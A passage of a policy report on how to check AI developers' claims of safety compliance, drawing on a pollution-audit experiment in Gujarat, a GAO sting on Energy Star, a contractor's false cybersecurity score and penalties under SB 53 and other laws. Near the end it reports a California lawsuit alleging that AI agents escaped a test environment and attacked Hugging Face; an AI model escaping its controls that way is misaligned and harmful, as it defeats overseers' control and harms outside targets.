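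The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. That would leave about six in every 100 reports false, down from 29. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, mainly in water pollution, which J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India* calls a priority for the regulator.

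Because plants were chosen at random for the new system, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than either American study. But the plants received all the changes together, so simply comparing the two groups can't show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, the fee or the second checks. The state also used the audit results to enforce its pollution laws. If it hadn't, auditors might still have become more truthful, but the plants would have had less reason to clean up.

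None of the changes gave auditors more access or a stricter limit to apply. The experiment therefore supports making auditors independent and checking their work, but it doesn't show whether a deep audit, such as AAL-2, changes conduct more than a shallow one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment for all such audits in 2015.

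### Applying the Gujarat changes to AI audits

Some of the changes made in Gujarat would transfer to frontier AI better than others. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and an established way to measure their pollution, while frontier AI has a few developers, few qualified auditors and models that change every few weeks.

| Change in Gujarat | How it could work for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
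| Random assignment | A regulator draws the auditor from an accredited list | With three names on the list, and one of them barred by a conflict of interest, a draw settles very little |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a fund, which pays auditors | Audits differ in size, so the fund needs several rates |
| Second checks | Another team repeats part of the audit on a saved copy of the same model | The second team needs the same access as the first |
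| Bonus for accuracy | The fund rewards auditors whose results hold up | Nobody knows a model's true capability, so two teams with equally weak tools would both earn the bonus |

The central fund looks easiest to adopt because it doesn't require more auditors, but on its own it wouldn't stop a developer from picking a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

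If a regulator audited five developers a year and re-examined 20% of the audits, as in Gujarat, it would check only one developer. Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would work better. Suppose an auditor records 10 of Tarnbrook's 40 cyber tasks as unsolved although the model can reliably solve them. A second team that repeats eight randomly chosen tasks has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the ten. The team would have to use a saved copy of the model because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government approval and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could run these checks.

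Repeating a task catches false records better than it catches poor methods, so the new team should be allowed to choose its own tools for some of the second checks.

### What AI developers publish and what they do

King and Lenox could study firms' conduct because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year. AI has no comparable public record. Brundage and colleagues observe that what AI companies publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

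This limits what anyone can learn from the two best-known sets of voluntary promises. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and to protect the model weights. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. An outsider can check the Seoul promise by looking for the document. The promise to protect weights is harder to check, because a company with excellent security may say little about it, while a careless one may publish a confident description. A grader working from public documents would probably rate the careless company higher.

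The SaferAI scores have the same limit. In a few cases, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, outsiders could compare a promise with what the company did. Such a case can establish a breach, but outsiders can learn little from it about how often companies break promises. Watchdogs find the breaches that are visible from outside, and nobody counts the promises that companies kept. A count of breaches would also leave out changes to the promises themselves, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

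Some indexes repeatedly score developers on how much they disclose. These scores are worth tracking because Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed little. But a rising score doesn't prove that developers have become more careful. An average can also rise because a secretive company has dropped out or because the graders have changed the questions. A sound comparison therefore uses the same companies and the same questions, and separates questions about documents from questions about conduct.

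A count of reported incidents seems to measure conduct more directly, but it can penalise firms that report honestly. King and Lenox worried that firms that reported carefully would look dirtier than their peers, and AI has the same problem. If OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, as California alleges, a ranking by disclosed incidents would have made it look three times as safe as its own records did, and would have placed it above a rival that disclosed all 40 of its incidents.

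None of this AI evidence compares similar developers with and without an audit, a penalty or a compliance level, so drafters can use it to identify individual failures but not to determine which rule would have prevented them.

### Which features went with better conduct

Changes to auditors' incentives have the best support of the features tested, because the Gujarat experiment assigned them at random and measured pollution as well as audit reports. The changes worked in a state that also enforced its pollution limits, so a drafter shouldn't expect the same result from independent audits that no authority acts on.

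Outside surveillance was also associated with better conduct among the American facilities, though regulators didn't choose at random which ones to watch. The evidence on sanctions is more indirect. Responsible Care had no working penalties and its members did no better than other firms, but King and Lenox had no programme with penalties to compare it with. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it. The nuclear example fits this view, but the nuclear industry differs from the chemical industry in several other ways.

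No study here isolates the effect of levels. King and Lenox compared members with non-members, Short and Toffel examined whether facilities kept a promise, and the plants in Gujarat faced the same limits under both systems. Neither the STREAM scores nor the survey of defence contractors compares firms under a graded scheme with similar firms outside one.

The Gujarat figures give one reason for caution about levels. Auditors chosen by the plants reported far too many results just under the legal limit, and each extra level gives firms another threshold to stay under, so a scheme with four levels has three. If developers must treat a model as dangerous once it solves 20 of 40 tasks, a run of reported scores of 18 and 19 should prompt a second check.

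A regulator could test the effect of levels directly by phasing them in. The Illinois audits will start for all large developers at once, so there will be no similar group without audits to compare them with. A state could instead randomly choose which of each developer's models get the deeper audit first, then compare how many problems developers fix before release in the two groups of models. With perhaps a dozen new models a year, it would take several years to detect anything but a large effect, and the audits would change in the meantime.

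## Checking a claim of conformity, and what follows if it is false

Nobody has yet shown that compliance levels change what AI developers do, so a customer, journalist or official can't infer much from a label and has to check each claim. Suppose that in March 2027 Tarnbrook says on its website, "We signed the EU Code", "We are ISO/IEC 42001 certified" and "We follow our published framework". Even if all three claims are true, a reader could still know almost nothing about how Tarnbrook tested its newest model.

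### Eight questions, in order

1. Which standard, and which version? If the claim names no document ("we meet the highest safety standards"), there is nothing to check it against.
2. Which level? Find out whether the level describes what the company owes, how much of it the company has done, or how thoroughly somebody checked.
3. Which model, or which part of the company?
4. Who checked? If the company names an outside body, ask that body.
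5. What access did the checker have? An auditor who read documents can't vouch for test logs.
6. On what date? Compare it with the release date of the model on sale and with any later changes.
7. What did the check leave out? Look for excluded controls, redactions and gaps that the company still has to close.
8. What would void the claim? Examples are a new model version, an expired certificate or a revised framework.

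The early questions are the easiest to answer and often settle the matter. If a company won't answer one, it is safest to assume the less favourable answer. For example, if the company doesn't name who checked its conformity, the safest assumption is that it assessed itself.

For Tarnbrook, the answers might look like this:

| Question | "We signed the EU Code" | "We are ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | "We follow our published framework" |
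|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and version | Code of July 2025, all chapters | 2023 edition | Version 3, January 2027 |
| Level | None | None: a company gets the certificate or doesn't | None |
| Model or part | Its general-purpose models | The team that builds its hiring tool | Its frontier models |
| Checker | Nobody, before it signed | A certification body | Tarnbrook |
| Access | None | That team's documents, records and staff | Everything |
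| Date | August 2025 | October 2026 | Not stated |
| Left out | The public sees only summaries, if any | The frontier models and three controls | A redacted chapter on security |
| What would void it | Withdrawal from the Code | Expiry, suspension or withdrawal | A broken commitment |

### "We signed the EU Code"

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories, so a reader can quickly check whether a company has signed the Code and which chapters it signed. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI, for instance, signed only the safety and security chapter. A company with no systemic-risk model could sign all three, and none of the ten safety commitments would apply to it.

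The signature shows that Tarnbrook made a public promise. It is no evidence that Tarnbrook has kept the promise, because a company can sign without passing an inspection. Even full adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A reader who wants more evidence should ask for the summary of the report on the model in question, and ask whether outside evaluators tested that model or Tarnbrook used one of the exceptions.

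### "We are ISO/IEC 42001 certified"

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation sets aims for its AI work, assesses the risks and corrects mistakes. A certification body separate from ISO audits the organisation's documents and then its practice. It normally issues a certificate for three years and returns every year for a smaller audit. Tarnbrook's claim about this standard is the only one of its three that rests on a third-party assessment.

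The document to ask for is the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. To write it, the company assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with the 38 reference controls in an annex to the standard. Tarnbrook might include the control on verifying and validating its AI systems but exclude three on suppliers because it builds the hiring tool on its own.

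The auditor examines whether those reasons hold and whether the company does what it chose to do. But the standard contains no threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and Tarnbrook defines its own tests and pass marks even under the control on validation. The certificate therefore establishes that one team had a working routine for managing AI risks in October 2026, but not that any model is safe.

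The scope printed on the certificate is just as important. Tarnbrook's frontier models fall outside it, so placing the certificate next to an advertisement for them would mislead readers even though the certificate is genuine. A company can also keep its statement of applicability confidential, and then readers can't tell which controls it excluded.

### "We follow our published framework"

A claim of conformity is a self-assessment, but it can have legal consequences. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework.

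A reader can check the claim by listing every firm commitment in the version of the framework that applied on the model's release date and looking for evidence of each in the transparency report. Under SB 53, a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

Suppose Tarnbrook's framework contains 12 firm commitments. Its report gives evidence that it met seven and doesn't mention four. In the last, Tarnbrook promised that an outside team would test the safeguards, but the report states that no third party took part. The reader can fairly allege one breach and ask about the four commitments the report doesn't mention. Tarnbrook may have redacted the evidence for those four, for example to protect trade secrets or security. If so, it must describe what kind of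 information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still obtain it.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that the framework is demanding. Ambiguous wording can also make it unclear whether a developer complied, as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Fifteen labels for invented products

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, created four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how these companies applied for the label on 20 products that didn't exist.

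Energy Star certified 15 of the products. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system approved it because its energy figures were plausible, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor received the label within 30 minutes. Energy Star did query a dehumidifier claimed to be 20% more efficient than any rival, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

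The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products:

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent verification required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent verification required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Even for those four, the requirement worked only when officials followed it up. They rejected a ventilating fan after the testing body told them it had never tested the fan. For a room air cleaner, GAO left the laboratory's file number blank and confirmed by email that the product met the safety standard. Energy Star approved it, although the picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached.

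GAO designed its products to probe the approval process and didn't test goods already on sale, so its figures can't show how many real labels were false. Officials said they also relied on tests of products in shops, on competitors reporting each other, and on a warning that false statements were a crime. GAO pointed out that the warning cited the wrong title of the US Code and was missing from some forms.

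The two agencies in charge were already planning to have independent laboratories test most product types before certification. Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme revamped its standards and certification after GAO's embarrassing findings. Since 2011, an outside body has had to certify a product before it can carry the label.

Tarnbrook's claim to follow its framework resembles an Energy Star claim before the reform. Tarnbrook publishes a document, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare it with the test logs.

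### A score of 104 that was really −142

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, had to meet cybersecurity requirements under its contracts with the US Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 to the defence department, on a scale from −203 to 110 that CMMC also uses. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142.

The company didn't correct its score in the department's database until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served a subpoena. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* confirms both scores and the dates. In the 2025 settlement, MORSECORP admitted these facts and also admitted that it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for its systems until January 2021, the month it reported the score of 104.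 The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the $4.6 million.

Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after a third party found a lower one. The consultant's assessment was independent and apparently competent, but it went to the company, and an official who looked up MORSECORP's score in early 2023 would still have found 104. A private audit of Tarnbrook could likewise leave a false claim on its website.

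### SB 53's good-faith exception and its fines

SB 53's bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a framework don't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If Tarnbrook announces that it ran all 40 cyber tasks because its logs showed 40 results, and engineers later find that two were corrupted, the exception probably protects it. If the chief executive sincerely believes that the tests took place but never asked anyone, the statement may not be reasonable enough to qualify.

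A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty also applies if the developer breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to publish or send a required document. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while discussing the bill.

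For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. The total could rise if a court counted every repetition of a false statement as a separate violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. It also sets no penalty for smaller developers, so if Tarnbrook had trained a frontier model and earned only $100 million, it could break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk without owing anything under SB 53. The attorney general might still try to use a broader law, since SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place.

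The state also has to find out that a statement is false. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report to the authorities any false statements about a framework or failure to follow it. The law's new protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who noticed a false claim would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

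### Fines and lawsuits under other laws

| Law | False statements it covers | Who can act | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Deceptive business practices | Mainly public prosecutors | Court orders; up to $2,500 per violation |
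| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive claims in commerce | The Federal Trade Commission | Orders to stop; fines mainly for breaking an order |
| US securities law | Material misstatements to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors | Fines, repayment of gains, damages |
| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claims for federal money | The Justice Department and whistleblowers | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |

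The AI Act's limit on fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million also applies when a provider of a general-purpose model breaches its duties under the Act. If Tarnbrook had a turnover of €600 million, it could owe up to €18 million. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the Code, which gives companies a small financial reason to sign.

The AI Act doesn't generally prohibit false advertising about safety, but EU consumer law prohibits some of it. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that falsely tells consumers it has signed a code of conduct always commits an unfair practice. Breaking a commitment in such a code can also count as misleading if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the trader advertises that it is bound by the code. It is unsettled whether the AI Code qualifies as a code of conduct under the directive.

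US agencies have punished some false claims about AI, though most of those claims were about what a product could do. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. The same rules could apply if a developer told investors that it followed its safety framework when it didn't.

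The False Claims Act gives insiders the strongest incentives, because they can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. But it would apply to Tarnbrook's safety claims only if they mattered to a federal payment, such as one under a contract to supply its model to an agency. Making the same false claim on its public website wouldn't be enough.

### What an audit is worth in court under SB 813

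California's SB 813 is the voluntary scheme for officially recognised AI verifiers. Legislators considered giving developers a much stronger legal benefit than they finally did, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

- In an early draft, certification would have been an affirmative defence, a ground on which a developer could escape liability even if the rest of the claim succeeded.
- A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have rebutted it with evidence.
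- The final law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit over harm but doesn't let it decide the outcome.

Mondaq takes the final wording to suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the law doesn't specify whom an audit helps. If an auditor told Tarnbrook that its cyber test used poor tools and Tarnbrook released the model anyway, the audit would be useful evidence for someone the model later harmed.

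The final law is better for readers than the early draft, which would have made a lenient verifier extremely valuable to developers by treating certification as a complete defence. SB 813 also makes clear that the state isn't endorsing any model, so Tarnbrook couldn't truthfully advertise a favourable audit as "California approval".

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No court or agency appears to have fined a frontier developer for falsely claiming to follow its safety framework. The February allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex could have become the first test of SB 53 and cost OpenAI millions of dollars, according to Nolan, but no public case followed.

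State attorneys general have turned to broader laws instead. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, alleging deceptive practices, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. Florida's attorney general also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, among other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Granting that request would impose an outside check that SB 53 doesn't require.

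California's lawsuit of 16 November is the closest thing to a case about a false safety claim. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. That admission makes "constant oversight" hard to defend if OpenAI did promise it, though no court has ruled on the allegations.

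The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, perhaps because of the remedies California is seeking. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but the Associated Press reported that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. The Unfair Competition Law also covers assurances about ordinary security, so the state doesn't have to show that those assurances concerned a catastrophic risk.

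Getting evidence from OpenAI has been slow. California subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that by November the state was complaining that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that the complaint describes the company's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. If an attorney general with a subpoena struggles to get test records, a customer with eight questions shouldn't expect to get them more easily.

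### Do heavy penalties make developers promise less?

SB 53 already gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, and higher penalties would give them a stronger one. The ban on misleading statements similarly gives executives a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk, since they can't mislead anyone about it if they say nothing. If they stay silent, the public loses warnings from the people who know the models best.

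This objection is sound, but it applies only where developers decide what to promise, as they do under flexible requirements that leave the framework's content to the company, or when they volunteer more than the legal minimum. Tarnbrook can't shorten the list of ten topics in SB 53 or give itself 60 days to report an incident, so higher penalties for breaking those fixed duties wouldn't lead it to promise less, though they could lead it to interpret the definition of an incident more narrowly.

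It also applies less in the EU than in California, because the Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 no matter how vague the provider's framework is.

The evidence that penalties have had this effect is thin. xAI weakened promises in its framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the penalties can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53, which Gallagher says attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, is better evidence for the objection. But a company might separate its legal duties from its wider policies just to make both clearer.

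A drafter can reduce the problem by fixing a minimum content for frameworks, so that vagueness is no longer the safest choice, and by punishing concealment more heavily than an honest failure. For example:

> A developer that learns that a published statement about its compliance is materially wrong must correct it within ten days, wherever it published the statement, and must tell the regulator how the error arose. If the developer discovers, reports and corrects a breach before an investigation begins, the penalty must not exceed one tenth of the usual maximum.

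With SB 53's maximum of $1 million, Tarnbrook would pay at most $100,000 if it admitted skipping two of its 40 tasks, and up to $1 million if it hid this. It could then promise all 40 without risking the full fine for a shortfall it admitted. Under such a rule, MORSECORP would have had ten days to correct its score instead of leaving it in the database for eleven months. The discount should shrink for repeated breaches, because a rich developer could otherwise treat $100,000 as the price of skipping a test.
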